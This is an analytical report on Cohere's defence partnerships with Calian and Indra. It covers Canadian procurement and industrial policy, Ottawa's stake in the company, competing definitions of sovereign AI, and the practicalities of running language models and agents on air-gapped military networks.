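Credit under the benefits policy cannot have been TKMS's main reason for buying. BNN Bloomberg's *German submarine CEO says Canadian business will benefit from tighter European ties* (2026) gives an estimate of C$24 billion for the submarine project. A contract worth between C$10 million and C$99 million would cover between 0.04 and 0.4 per cent of an obligation that size. TKMS mentioned only "potential alignment" with the policy. It most likely wanted the software as well, and thought that buying it from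 a Canadian company would not hurt its bid.

Canada and TKMS were still negotiating in late November, and the government has given itself until the end of 2027 to finish. TKMS has agreements with more than 40 Canadian companies and forecast during the competition that it could put C$86 billion into the Canadian economy. Quwa points out that this is a projection and that only commitments in the final contract will be enforceable. Cohere's agreement is one of the few that are already contracts.

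Hanwha remains in reserve in case the talks with TKMS fail. It has been building closer ties with the United States and pursuing a possible submarine order from Saudi Arabia, according to Shephard Media's *Hanwha Ocean deepens US ties and eyes Saudi submarine prospect*. Nothing public has come of its memorandum with Cohere. The shipyard part of the memorandum could in principle go ahead without a Canadian order, but Hanwha now has less reason to pursue it.

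### Canada's defence spending and industrial strategy

These companies are competing for a lot of money. In 2025–26, Canada reached NATO's older target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence, and it has promised to reach 5 per cent by 2035. The 2025 federal budget includes more than C$81 billion for defence over five years. Canada is also investing about C$87 billion over 20 years in continental defence, including NORAD, the air defence command it shares with the United States.

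The Canadian government wants much more of its defence spending to stay in the country. The target in its Defence Industrial Strategy is to award 70 per cent of defence acquisitions to Canadian firms within a decade, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy*. The Prime Minister has put the opportunities at C$180 billion in defence procurement and C$290 billion in related capital investment over ten years. These are estimates of what companies might compete for, and Parliament has not approved all of the spending.

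Under the strategy's "Build–Partner–Buy" approach, officials are supposed to choose between building equipment in Canada, developing it with allies and buying it from abroad. The government treats both GlobalEye and the submarines as partnerships. A language model from Cohere would fit "build" much better than either.

Ottawa also has a Buy Canadian policy, which gives Canadian suppliers and Canadian content an advantage in large federal purchases, both civilian and military. This policy affects which suppliers the government chooses, whereas the benefits policy governs where the winning supplier spends. Buy Canadian doesn't explain Cohere's known federal licences, which cost less than C$1 million each and were too small to count as large purchases.

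The new Defence Investment Agency runs Canada's biggest defence purchases, including the submarine and GlobalEye negotiations. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it on 2 October 2025 to bring expertise together and make decisions faster, according to the Government of Canada (2026). The government planned to introduce legislation in 2026 to make it a separate organisation with its own purchasing powers. Companies like Saab and TKMS therefore have one main buyer to persuade, and it has been instructed to consider Canadian industry.

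### How far this explains the Calian and Indra agreements

Calian needs Cohere for industrial credit much less than a foreign contractor does. The benefits policy also applies to Canadian companies that win contracts, but one with a large Canadian workforce can meet much of its obligation by doing the contract work.

The 70 per cent target is probably a better explanation. Calian wants to be the company that brings Canadian technology into the forces, and an agreement with Cohere lets it offer AI without depending on an American supplier. The May changes to the benefits policy could also help. They give higher credits for investments by established Canadian firms with strong domestic supply chains, and for work done directly with small businesses, which is the purpose of Calian VENTURES. But Calian can hardly have arranged the Cohere agreement in response to a policy announced one day earlier,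 unless it knew the changes were coming.

Foreign contractors with obligations to meet could also fund VENTURES, because they need Canadian firms to invest in, though Calian has not named them among its planned sources of funding. Calian may face some competition from the government, which announced a "concierge" service at CANSEC to help defence firms of all sizes navigate federal programmes and purchasing. A small software company might use that service instead of a private intermediary.

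The benefits policy is a poor explanation for Indra's agreement with Cohere. Indra would owe Canada business only if it won a Canadian defence contract, and neither company has linked the memorandum to one. The agreement grew out of a state visit, and Indra, as a large, partly state-owned Spanish company, had good reason to have an agreement ready to sign.

Access to EU defence loans may be another motive. In February 2026 Canada joined Security Action for Europe, an EU programme that lends governments money for defence purchases, and is the only non-EU member. Quwa expects this to give Canadian firms a way into European defence purchasing. If so, Indra might find a Canadian language model easier to include in EU-financed projects than an American one. Neither Indra nor Cohere has given this as a reason, so it is a guess.

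### Ottawa's investment in Cohere

The federal government went further than any of these companies on 29 October 2026, when it committed to buying up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. This is separate from the roughly US$1.6 billion (about C$2.2 billion) that Cohere had raised from investors by May.

The government will pay in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on its progress. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Cohere has agreed to:

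- create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters;
- invest in research partnerships in Canada and create openings for students and recent graduates;
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

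The computing commitment is larger than the whole federal investment, so Cohere will have to find part of the money elsewhere. The headquarters condition looks easier to meet, because Cohere plans to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin after its merger with Aleph Alpha, and the wording does not require Toronto to be the only one. The government has not said how large each stage will be, or whether it would withhold money if Cohere created, say, 700 jobs instead of 1,000.

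The private investors in the announcement are the chipmaker Nvidia, the Canadian telecommunications company Bell and the German retailer Schwarz Group. The investment is part of a financing round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*), so Ottawa's C$1.6 billion would be less than a quarter of a full round. A month earlier, the Globe and Mail had reported talks on a smaller round of US$2 billion to US$3 billion, which would value Cohere at US$20 billion (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). At about that valuation, C$1.6 billion would buy roughly 6 per cent of the company.

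### Will Ottawa favour Cohere?

One risk is that the government will buy Cohere's products even when others are better or cheaper. ISED is responsible for promoting the industry, and its *2026-27 Departmental Plan* says that Canada's new AI strategy will consider "scaling up Canadian AI champions" as a priority. ISED also bought North in March and runs the policy under which contractors earn credit for buying from companies like Cohere. Its deputy minister, Philip Jennings, posed with executives from Cohere and Hanwha when they signed their memorandum. The government will now also be a Cohere shareholder.

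Officials would have a reason to favour Cohere even without an order to do so. When Prime Minister Carney announced the investment, he said that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". An official choosing between Cohere and a foreign supplier would know that picking Cohere would please him and that picking the foreign supplier might require an explanation.

A stake in Cohere would give Ottawa little financial incentive to overpay the company. If Ottawa owned 6 per cent and overpaid by C$10 million, its share of the extra money would be only about C$600,000, leaving taxpayers about C$9.4 million worse off. The political incentive to buy from Cohere is stronger. Ministers have publicly associated themselves with 1,000 jobs and a "Canadian success story", and the easiest way for a government to help a struggling software company is to buy its software.

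Carney's main defence is that the investment gives buyers more choice. Without a strong Canadian supplier, he argues, businesses and governments have less control over where their sensitive data is stored and who can use it. He also says Ottawa is investing on a "commercial basis", alongside private investors. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, argues that companies should not have to leave Canada to grow. Cohere said in the government's announcement that the money would help it compete "at the highest level globally". This partly addresses the worry, because a company that can win customers abroad depends less on favours at home.

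The argument about choice is reasonable, but it holds only if officials remain free to choose another supplier. In its announcement, the government set conditions for Cohere but none for the departments that might buy from it. The private investment is also an imperfect check on the government's judgment. It suggests that others think the shares are worth buying, but Nvidia, one of the investors, also sells the chips that AI companies need and could benefit from Cohere's spending on computing even if the shares did badly.

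So far there is little evidence that the government has favoured Cohere in its purchases. Government staff can choose rival models in CanChat, Shared Services left Cohere off its first short list for productivity tools, and the known contracts are small. But ISED bought North without a competition, so nobody outside the department can tell how it compared with the alternatives. All of this also happened before Ottawa agreed to become a shareholder, so it is a poor guide to what officials will do next.

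Governments can own a company and also buy from it, as Spain does with Indra. A defence ministry may have good reasons to pay more for a model it can control, or to accept a somewhat weaker one. If so, it should be able to say in advance how much that control is worth, and test Cohere's model against others on the same tasks. Without such a test, the ministry could use the word "sovereign" to justify buying whatever Cohere sells.

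Military purchases would be harder to check than purchases of office software, because the armed forces can keep both the requirements and the test results secret. The auditor general and the parliamentary budget officer might be able to help. The Conservatives have already asked both to examine how the government chose Saab's GlobalEye aircraft, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa takes next step in negotiations on possible GlobalEye purchase from Saab* (2026). That request doesn't cover Cohere, but the party could request a similar review of a military AI contract.

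## What makes an AI system sovereign

The only meaning of "sovereign" that fits both agreements is control by the user. In this sense, an AI system is sovereign if the customer decides what happens to the software and data and can keep the system running, whoever made it. The word cannot mean "made in our own country", because both Calian and Indra use it, and a Cohere language model is a domestic product for the Canadian Armed Forces but an import for Spain's.

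Plenty of people mean something else by the word, so a buyer can easily expect one kind of sovereignty and pay for another.

### Definitions in use

*Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) calls "sovereign AI" a catch-all term. People use it to mean controlling the data an AI system learns from or processes, being able to train advanced models from scratch, or just keeping sensitive information inside the country. These differ enormously in cost, and Nolan points out that a government can claim progress on sovereignty without attempting the harder ones.

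Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in an October announcement that true sovereignty depends on the ability to "build, adopt, and govern AI on our own terms". This is one of the stricter definitions, because a country that imports its models can adopt and govern them on its own terms but has not built them.

The market research company IDC gives a more formal definition in a report that Cohere paid for, *The state of sovereign AI adoption* (Lava and Law, 2026). The report defines sovereign AI as "free choice and control" over how an organisation designs, runs, maintains and governs its AI, and over the underlying technology. Almost no organisation meets this definition if it is taken literally, because the underlying technology includes the chips. The definition also leaves out the supplier's nationality, which benefits companies like Cohere that want to sell sovereign AI abroad.

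For the same report, IDC surveyed 508 people who influence AI purchases at large organisations in Canada, the United States, Britain and Germany. Asked to explain sovereign AI in their own words, 52 per cent described local or national control and 27 per cent mentioned less dependence on foreigners. Only 7 per cent mentioned where data is stored or who controls the infrastructure. One in three had trouble describing the idea. Cohere has an interest in showing that buyers need help, and the survey included nobody in Spain, but the respondents' confusion matches Nolan's account.

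In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for buying cloud services, which scores suppliers separately on eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law and supply chains. The EU is also drafting a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. The highest level requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from non-EU law. The levels are for sensitive public work in health, finance and the courts, so they may never apply to an army's command software. Cohere would almost certainly fail the highest level if Spain's defence ministry adopted it anyway.

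### Six separate conditions

These definitions combine at least six conditions, which a buyer can check one at a time:

- Data location: which country the data is in, and whose machines hold it.
- Jurisdiction: which governments can legally order the supplier to hand over data or stop work.
- Ownership: who holds the supplier's shares and votes, and could sell the company or change its plans.
- Continued use: whether the customer has a copy of the model's weights, and both the technical means and the legal right to keep running them if the supplier withdraws.
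- Hardware: where the chips and computers come from, and who could block replacements.
- Maintenance: who can repair the software, and who can retrain the model when it goes out of date.

A system can meet one condition and fail another. The 2018 US CLOUD Act lets American authorities with a valid order make a cloud provider under US jurisdiction hand over data that it controls, even if the server is in Madrid. Spanish law alone therefore does not protect data stored in Spain with such a provider.

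Who owns a provider can matter for sovereignty even when nobody plans to move its servers. In May 2026 Dutch officials blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that runs the Dutch digital identity system. Stan reports that they objected to what American ownership would mean for the system, even though the deal was worth only €100 million.

A supplier may also cut off a customer to comply with the laws of a jurisdiction where neither is based. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake. Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's services, including email, to comply with the sanctions. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

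### Cohere for a Canadian and a Spanish buyer

The table assumes that each country's forces would run Cohere's software on machines under their own control, as the two agreements suggest.

| Condition | Canadian forces | Spanish forces |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | Met | Met |
| Jurisdiction | Partly met: Canadian law applies, but US law may too | Not met: Canadian law applies, and US law may too |
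| Ownership | Partly met: a Canadian company with many foreign investors | Not met |
| Continued use | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Hardware | Not met | Not met |
| Maintenance | Met within Canada, but by Cohere and not the forces | Partly met: Indra may be able to adapt a model, but Cohere would build the next one |

Canada does better than Spain on jurisdiction, ownership and maintenance, because these depend on where Cohere is based. The two countries do equally well on data location and continued use, which depend on how the customer installs and licenses the software. "Sovereign" therefore applies to both Calian and Indra only in the sense of control by the user.

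In Spain's case, even the location of the data needs checking. IndraMind is supposed to provide or arrange the computing, and "arrange" could mean renting machines from another company. Indra has not said whose machines it would use.

Continued use may be the condition that buyers most often overestimate. Aidan Gomez says that customers want to own their AI, but the Canadian government's two known licences from Cohere each last only a year. When a licence expires, a customer can lose the right to use a model even if it holds a complete copy. Nolan reports that Cohere cannot remotely access disconnected installations or revoke service. Even so, the contract determines what the customer may lawfully do without Cohere.

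A careful defence ministry would therefore ask for a permanent right to run the last version it received. It could also ask for escrow, in which a third party holds the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails or withdraws. Neither Calian nor Indra has said whether its agreement includes such terms.

The Investment Canada Act lets the Canadian government review a foreign takeover of Cohere on national security grounds and block it. Spain has no such power, so if an American company offered to buy Cohere, the Spanish government could object only as a customer.

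Spain has alternatives to relying on Cohere for maintenance. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has used public money to train ALIA, a family of language models that covers Spain's official languages and whose weights anyone can download. Spanish engineers could retrain those models without asking a foreign company, although the models were also trained on Nvidia chips. The Indra memorandum would do more to build the national defence AI capabilities that SEPI wants if Indra's staff learned to adapt and maintain Cohere's models.

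### American investors, chips and laws

Cohere is a Canadian company backed by a good deal of American money and equipment. Trinh (2026) reports in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* that it has more than 60 investors, including Nvidia, and a valuation of C$36 billion, higher than the figure reported before the federal investment. At that valuation, Ottawa's full C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.4 per cent of the company, giving the government some influence but nowhere near control, unless its shares carry special votes.

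Cohere's reliance on Nvidia's chips matters more than Nvidia's stake in the company. A minority shareholder cannot normally order a company to drop a customer, but a company that cannot buy chips will struggle to train its next model. Cohere could turn to AMD, another of its investors, but AMD is also American. Nvidia and AMD both depend on factories in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips.

Because Cohere has a headquarters in San Francisco, it will find it hard to argue that American courts have no authority over it. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets policy for federal IT, concluded in a white paper on public cloud services that Canada would not have full sovereignty over its data while its supplier was subject to foreign law.

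The CLOUD Act, though, is a smaller threat to a disconnected military network than it sounds, because American authorities can demand only data that the provider possesses or controls. If a model runs on a Canadian base and Cohere cannot access it, Cohere has no data from it to hand over. The risk returns when staff send error logs or sample documents to Cohere for help, or when a less sensitive part of the same project runs on a cloud that Cohere operates. Soldiers may think of the project as one system even though only part of it has this protection.

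US export law could affect future supplies more than existing data. It covers software and technical information sent from the United States, and some foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology. If Cohere sent a model's weights from San Francisco to Madrid, that would count as an American export. Ordinary commercial software can usually go to an ally without a licence, but the US government can change the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and listed Canada and Spain among its closest allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before most companies had to comply.

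Spain also has to consider Canadian export law, which controls software specially designed for military use. A version of Cohere's model adapted for a Spanish command system might need a Canadian export permit, but an office assistant for Spain's defence ministry probably would not. Indra's project could therefore depend more on the Canadian government's approval as it gets closer to the military work in the memorandum.

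### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere's planned merger with the German company Aleph Alpha would make it more European, but probably not enough to pass a strict EU ownership test. Cohere's shareholders would own roughly 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to Stan. A source familiar with the deal described it in April as Cohere buying Aleph Alpha, though both companies call it a merger (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

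Gomez would remain chief executive. Cohere says that Ilhan Scheer, now joint chief executive of Aleph Alpha, would become chief operating officer when the deal closes. Riehl reports that Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, would become chief research officer. Germans would therefore run the company's operations and research, giving them more influence than a 10 per cent share would suggest.

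Schwarz Group, an Aleph Alpha shareholder, committed €500 million in "structured financing" when the companies announced their plan. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) says the companies chose Schwarz Group's cloud service, STACKIT, as the venture's technical backbone. STACKIT could suit Spanish customers who want to avoid American clouds and have no data centre of their own. But a Spanish ministry that used it would depend on a German retailer as well as a Canadian software company.

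Aleph Alpha would also bring experience of building models inside the EU. In October it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, as dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported. If the merged company continued that work in Heidelberg, a European customer would have a better chance of getting a model repaired or retrained during a dispute with North America.

The German government also wants formal guarantees. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that it plans to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, with extensive special rights, and is considering a larger stake. Germany's digital ministry said the guarantees would protect digital sovereignty. It described commitments to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. These resemble Cohere's promises to Ottawa and are mostly about industry,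 so they would do little to help a German agency whose software stopped working.

None of this protects Spain directly. When Cohere (2026) announced the definitive agreement, it called Canada and Germany its "home countries" and promised governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. Spain might benefit if Germany used its rights to keep the company reliable for all of Europe, but Spain would have no right to require this.

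The merger benefits Canada because a larger company with European customers is less likely to run out of money or sell itself to an American rival. But the Canadian government would share its national champion with a second government, whose wishes may differ from its own. For example, if money ran short and Cohere had to close a research centre, each government would want the closure to be in the other country.

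In September the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. In late November Knauth described the merger as agreed, and the companies do not appear to have announced its completion by early December. Stan noticed that Cohere's October announcement with the consulting firm PwC already listed Germany as one of its headquarters.

### Gomez's argument against renting

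Gomez argues that renting AI from a foreign provider is a national security risk. Set out step by step, with some connecting points that Nolan supplies, the argument is:

1. Hospitals, financial markets, military logistics and public services are coming to depend on AI.
2. A customer who rents a model over the internet can lose it if the provider, or the provider's government, decides to cut access.
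3. Governments do make such decisions.
4. Losing AI suddenly in a critical service would damage national security.
5. A customer who runs the model on domestic machines, with no remote access for the supplier, cannot lose it this way.
6. Democracies should therefore stop renting critical AI and control it from end to end.

A provider can clearly cut off a customer, but there is less evidence that governments will make it do so. Gomez cites the US government's move in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which he says has "woken everyone up". The move is a serious precedent because it shows the US government treating access to a commercial model as a matter of national security. But Mythos was among the most powerful models in the world, and the US government may care much less about who uses an ordinary model to search training manuals.

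In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had been supplying and that Ukraine was using in its war with Russia. It restored access within days. This is better evidence than the Mythos case that a friendly government might withdraw a military service to put pressure on a partner.

Whether a cut-off would damage national security depends on what the software is used for. If TKMS lost its internal search tool, staff would spend longer looking for documents. If a headquarters had used AI agents for three years to plan its supply convoys, and nobody there remembered how to do it by hand, losing them could be dangerous. Commanders can reduce that risk by making staff practise without the software, whoever supplies it.

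These steps support running critical models locally, but not the conclusion that the models have to come from a domestic company, or from Cohere. An American model on a disconnected Canadian server would be just as hard to switch off as a Canadian one. Google already sells its Gemini models to run on disconnected servers, and in November 2025 it announced a contract to supply NATO's communications agency with a disconnected cloud that it also calls sovereign.

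Gomez accepts that most countries cannot own every layer of the technology. He wants them to find partners for the layers they lack, and to "back champions and not spread our bets". This makes economic sense because training large models is too expensive for every country to do alone. But he also warns against systems with a single point of failure, and a country that puts all its money into one champion creates one. His two pieces of advice are compatible only if democracies back several champions and buyers can switch between them.

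### Hardware, allies and open models

Local control of the software does not end dependence on foreign hardware. Nolan cites figures from the research firm Epoch AI showing that the United States and China together hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) cites Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who argues that other advanced economies need access to computing from American- and Chinese-controlled supply chains to share in the benefits of AI. Gomez himself puts domestic control of chips, power and data centres first, ahead of the software control that Cohere's products provide.

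Still, losing access to new chips harms a customer more slowly than losing access to a rented model. A government can block the next shipment, but it cannot easily interfere with chips already running in a secure facility in Ottawa. The customer therefore has time to find another supplier, which a customer renting a model over the internet would not have.

Leicht also argues that these countries need access to the best foreign defensive technology to protect themselves from AI-powered threats. This weighs against buying at home, because a weaker domestic model is also a security risk. Goldman writes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have spent billions more on talent, chips and data centres.

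As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose a foreign model handles 95 of every 100 staff tasks correctly and a domestic one handles 85. Even if staff could do none of these tasks without a model, the foreign one would get more work done over a year unless it was unavailable for more than about 10.5 per cent of the time, or 38 days, and few suppliers are that unreliable.

The average is misleading for an army, however, because five days lost in a quiet February count the same as the first five days of a war. A cut-off is most likely during a political crisis, when a headquarters is also likely to need the software most. The best answer may be to use the stronger foreign model for routine work and keep a local one ready, if the ministry can afford both and makes its staff practise with the local one.

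Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are perhaps the strongest challenge to Cohere's sales pitch. Mistral, a French company, lets customers inspect and adapt such models and run them on their own machines, sometimes offline. It offers Spain local control similar to Cohere's and is also an EU company. Ministries can also download Chinese models, though users outside China worry that these favour the Chinese government's views on history and politics. Running a model offline does not remove bias or any hidden behaviour that its maker trained into it.

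After a ministry downloads a model, somebody has to connect it to the ministry's data, control who sees what, and fix it when it breaks. Cohere can reasonably charge for that work, but a customer could buy the same service from a domestic contractor such as Calian or Indra, using an open model. Cohere's claim to be the sovereign choice would then depend more on the quality of its models and support than on its nationality.

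### If the supplier had to stop overnight

Suppose a defence ministry uses AI agents to search documents and draft training plans, and a government orders the supplier to stop serving the ministry. The table shows what would probably still work if the supplier obeyed.

| Arrangement | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model on the supplier's servers abroad | Nothing; staff work by hand | Simple tasks, if the ministry has found a replacement | Most tasks, on another supplier's model |
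| Model in a domestic data centre that the supplier runs | The data is safe, but the agents probably stop | Simple tasks, on a replacement | Most tasks, on a replacement |
| Local copy with a one-year licence | Everything | Everything, but without fixes or support | Perhaps nothing, if the licence has expired |
| Local copy with permanent rights and trained staff | Everything | Everything; staff repair small faults | Nearly everything, on an ageing model |
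| Local open-weight model with trained staff | Everything | Everything; staff repair small faults | Everything, perhaps on a newer open model |

A domestic data centre gives limited protection if the supplier's employees hold the passwords and run the service, because they have to obey the order wherever the building is. The ministry keeps its files, which makes it easier to move to a replacement, but it loses the agents as quickly as a customer who rents from abroad.

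The ministry may not discover the problem with the one-year licence until well after the first month. If the software checks its licence date, it could shut down automatically when the licence expires. If it does not, officials will have to choose between breaking the contract and switching off software their staff rely on. An order issued in the eleventh month would leave them only weeks to decide.

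Hardware would be a manageable problem for the first year of an embargo. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a small military installation with eight chips would expect fewer than one such fault a year, so a few spares would last a long time. A ministry that wanted to retrain a large model would need thousands of chips, so an embargo would affect it much sooner.

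The model would become outdated in less obvious ways. It would have no information about new equipment or reorganised units unless staff supplied documents about them, and the supplier would not fix newly discovered security flaws. Agents would also start to fail as the software around them changed, though software changes more slowly on an isolated network than in an office connected to the internet.

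Canada's main exposure is to an American order affecting chips or Cohere's work in San Francisco, since Ottawa is very unlikely to order Cohere to abandon the Canadian forces. Spain faces the same risk, and Canada could also refuse or withdraw an export permit. The United States and Canada are both allies of Spain, but in March 2026 President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain in a dispute over the use of military bases. The same contract would protect either customer by giving it a local copy of the system, a permanent right to use it, and staff who know how to maintain it.

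A ministry can test this before it depends on the software. During an exercise, it could forbid all contact with the supplier for a month, set the system's clock past the end of the licence, and see which tasks its own staff can still carry out.

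## How a language model runs inside a closed military network

Running a language model with no link to its supplier is technically routine, and Cohere's newest large model can run on two high-end chips. Making the system safe enough for secret documents is harder, because many of the ways an AI agent can go wrong don't depend on an internet connection.

### Where the model can run

Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists the company's own online platform, the AI services of cloud companies such as Amazon, private cloud installations, and servers on the customer's premises, including those on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. For a military customer, the important differences are who can see the data and who can switch the system off.

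| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud service | The customer and some of the provider's staff | The provider |
| Private cloud partition | The customer, and possibly the cloud company | The customer or the cloud company |
| On-premises servers | The customer's users and administrators | The customer |
| Air-gapped network | The customer's users and administrators | The customer |

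On its shared service, Cohere normally keeps customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law or a contract requires it, or if it suspects misuse. Authorised employees and service providers can read them to fix faults or investigate problems. Some customers can arrange for Cohere to keep no prompts. Under its *Usage Policy*, Cohere can also suspend or end access for customers who break its rules.

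A private cloud partition is a section of a cloud company's data centre that only one customer can use. The customer manages the model there, and Cohere receives no prompts or answers. But the cloud company owns the machines and can close the account. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes the partition's protection as "somewhat less rigorous" than that of an on-premises installation.

"Private" deployments can also differ in who runs them. Cohere also sells Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated capacity managed by Cohere. SAP (2026), the German business software company, planned to add North to a cloud it operates in Canada, so its customers would depend on SAP's staff to keep the system running.

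With on-premises servers, the customer buys the hardware and its own administrators run it. In *Private deployments*, Cohere promises that it has "zero access" to the data. If the contract allows, it may still receive usage figures, such as how often and for how long people use the software. An army should probably refuse even this, since an outsider could infer from a sudden jump in activity at a headquarters that an operation was about to start.

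An air gap stops such reports, but an air-gapped network can still be large. Military networks for secret material often link many bases over encrypted lines while staying separate from the internet. Thousands of people may have accounts, and any of them could misuse the system or make a mistake.

Isolation also prevents Cohere from enforcing its usage policy, because the company cannot see what an air-gapped customer asks the model. The policy covers all Cohere products and prohibits some uses involving violence, and Cohere can change it by posting a new version online. A defence ministry would therefore be wise to specify in its contract which military uses are allowed.

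Neither Calian nor Indra has said which of these arrangements it would use.

### One request through North

Suppose a logistics officer asks North which of a battalion's trucks are due for inspection before an exercise, and tells it to book them into the workshop.

The officer logs in with their usual account, because North connects to the organisation's existing identity system. According to Cohere's *Introducing North* (2025), administrators decide which agents, tools and data sources each person can use. Kerner reports in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (2026) that North 2, released in October 2026, also lets administrators control which models people use and set spending limits.

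North then looks for relevant documents. A language model cannot read every file on a military network each time someone asks a question, so search software prepares the files in advance. It divides them into passages, and a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The small model also turns the officer's question into numbers, and the software finds the passages with the most similar numbers. Another model then sorts these passages by relevance.

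Cohere sells a search system, Compass, that works this way. It can read PDFs, slides and spreadsheets, and it applies permissions to individual documents, according to Cohere's *Compass points the way to useful business insights*. If the permissions are set correctly, the officer's search will find the battalion's maintenance schedule but not another unit's secret deployment plan.

The system sends the best passages to the language model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about trucks that did not appear in its training data. North's answer cites the documents and includes a written account of the model's reasoning. The citations are the more useful check, because that account does not always match how the model reached its answer.

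To book the workshop, the agent uses the workshop's booking system as a tool. North connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI to other software. Cohere's *North MCP Python SDK* (2025), a kit for building these connections, lets a tool read the officer's identity and obtain access tokens, digital keys for acting in other systems on the officer's behalf. The booking system can therefore refuse a request that the officer has no right to make, but a compromised tool could misuse the tokens. The kit also has a debugging mode that can expose login details, and Cohere warns developers never to switch it on in a live system.

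North's "autonomy policies" restrict agents to authorised actions and require them to ask a person before taking critical ones. The customer has to decide which actions are critical. The agent might book a routine inspection by itself but need the officer's approval to withdraw a truck from the exercise.

North also keeps logs. Cohere promises detailed records of changes to settings, permissions and resources, and administrators can see usage by each person and agent. If the agent booked the wrong trucks, an investigator would also want the officer's exact words, the passages the model received and every tool it used. In *Power workplace productivity*, Cohere promises "full data traceability and audit-ready logs". That may cover all of these records, but a military buyer should confirm that it does.

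North 2 adds memory, which lets an agent keep information from one session to the next. The officer would not have to explain the exercise again the following day. But the memory could carry a mistake forward or bring secret details from one task into another where they do not belong.

### Working without a connection

Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains how to get a model into an air-gapped network. Someone with a licence code downloads the software, packaged with most of what it needs to run, to a connected computer. They copy it into the closed network by a method the network's security rules allow, such as an approved disk or a device that passes data in only one direction. Administrators then load it onto the internal servers and test it.

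Cohere says a private installation typically takes less than a day to set up, but this can hardly include the security checks for a secret network.

After that, someone has to bring in anything new by hand. North's web search and its links to outside services such as Gmail and Slack stop working. The ministry can connect North to its own email and databases instead, but someone has to build and maintain those connections.

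Support is also slower, because Cohere's engineers cannot log in to look at a fault and an error log from a secret network may be secret too. The ministry needs either an engineer with a security clearance who can visit, or staff who can reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy of the system. Calian could help because it already has people working with the Canadian forces.

A new model needs testing as well as copying, because it may answer old questions differently. If a ministry imported the latest model every six months and spent three months testing it, its staff would always be using a model between three and nine months old. That delay would not matter much for finding maintenance records, but the ministry would need a faster procedure for versions that fix security flaws.

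### Memory and hardware

A model's weights are individual numbers called parameters, and the memory they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Command A, the Cohere model in the Canadian government's CanChat assistant, has 111 billion parameters, according to Cohere's *v1 API* documentation. Its weights therefore need 222 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter and 111 GB at one.

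Cohere released a larger model, Command A+, on 20 May 2026, the day it signed with Indra. It does not appear to have released a stronger one since. The table shows how much memory each model's weights need and the smallest number of 80 GB Nvidia H100 chips that could hold them.

| Bytes per parameter | Command A, 111 billion | Command A+, 218 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 222 GB, three chips | 436 GB, six chips |
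| 1 | 111 GB, two chips | 218 GB, three chips |
| 0.5 | 55.5 GB, one chip | 109 GB, two chips |

Cohere (2026) says that Command A+ can run on two Nvidia H100s or one newer B200. The table shows that two H100s are enough only if each parameter takes about half a byte. Storing the weights this compactly means rounding them ("extreme quantization", in VentureBeat's words), which can make a model less accurate. A ministry should test the rounded version, since that is the one its staff would use.

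Command A+ is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts that specialise during training. It uses only about 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes it faster, but the chips still have to hold nearly all the parameters because the next token may need different parts.

The model also needs working memory for each user. It stores intermediate results for the text it has read so that it does not have to process everything again for each new word. Cohere's 2025 technical report on Command A describes a design that keeps this small, in which three-quarters of the model's 64 layers look back over only the latest 4,096 tokens. At about 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, a request of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, takes:

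- 16 layers × 100,000 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 6.6 GB
- 48 layers × 4,096 tokens × 4,096 bytes = 0.8 GB

The total is 7.4 GB. If every layer looked back over the whole text, it would be about 26 GB.

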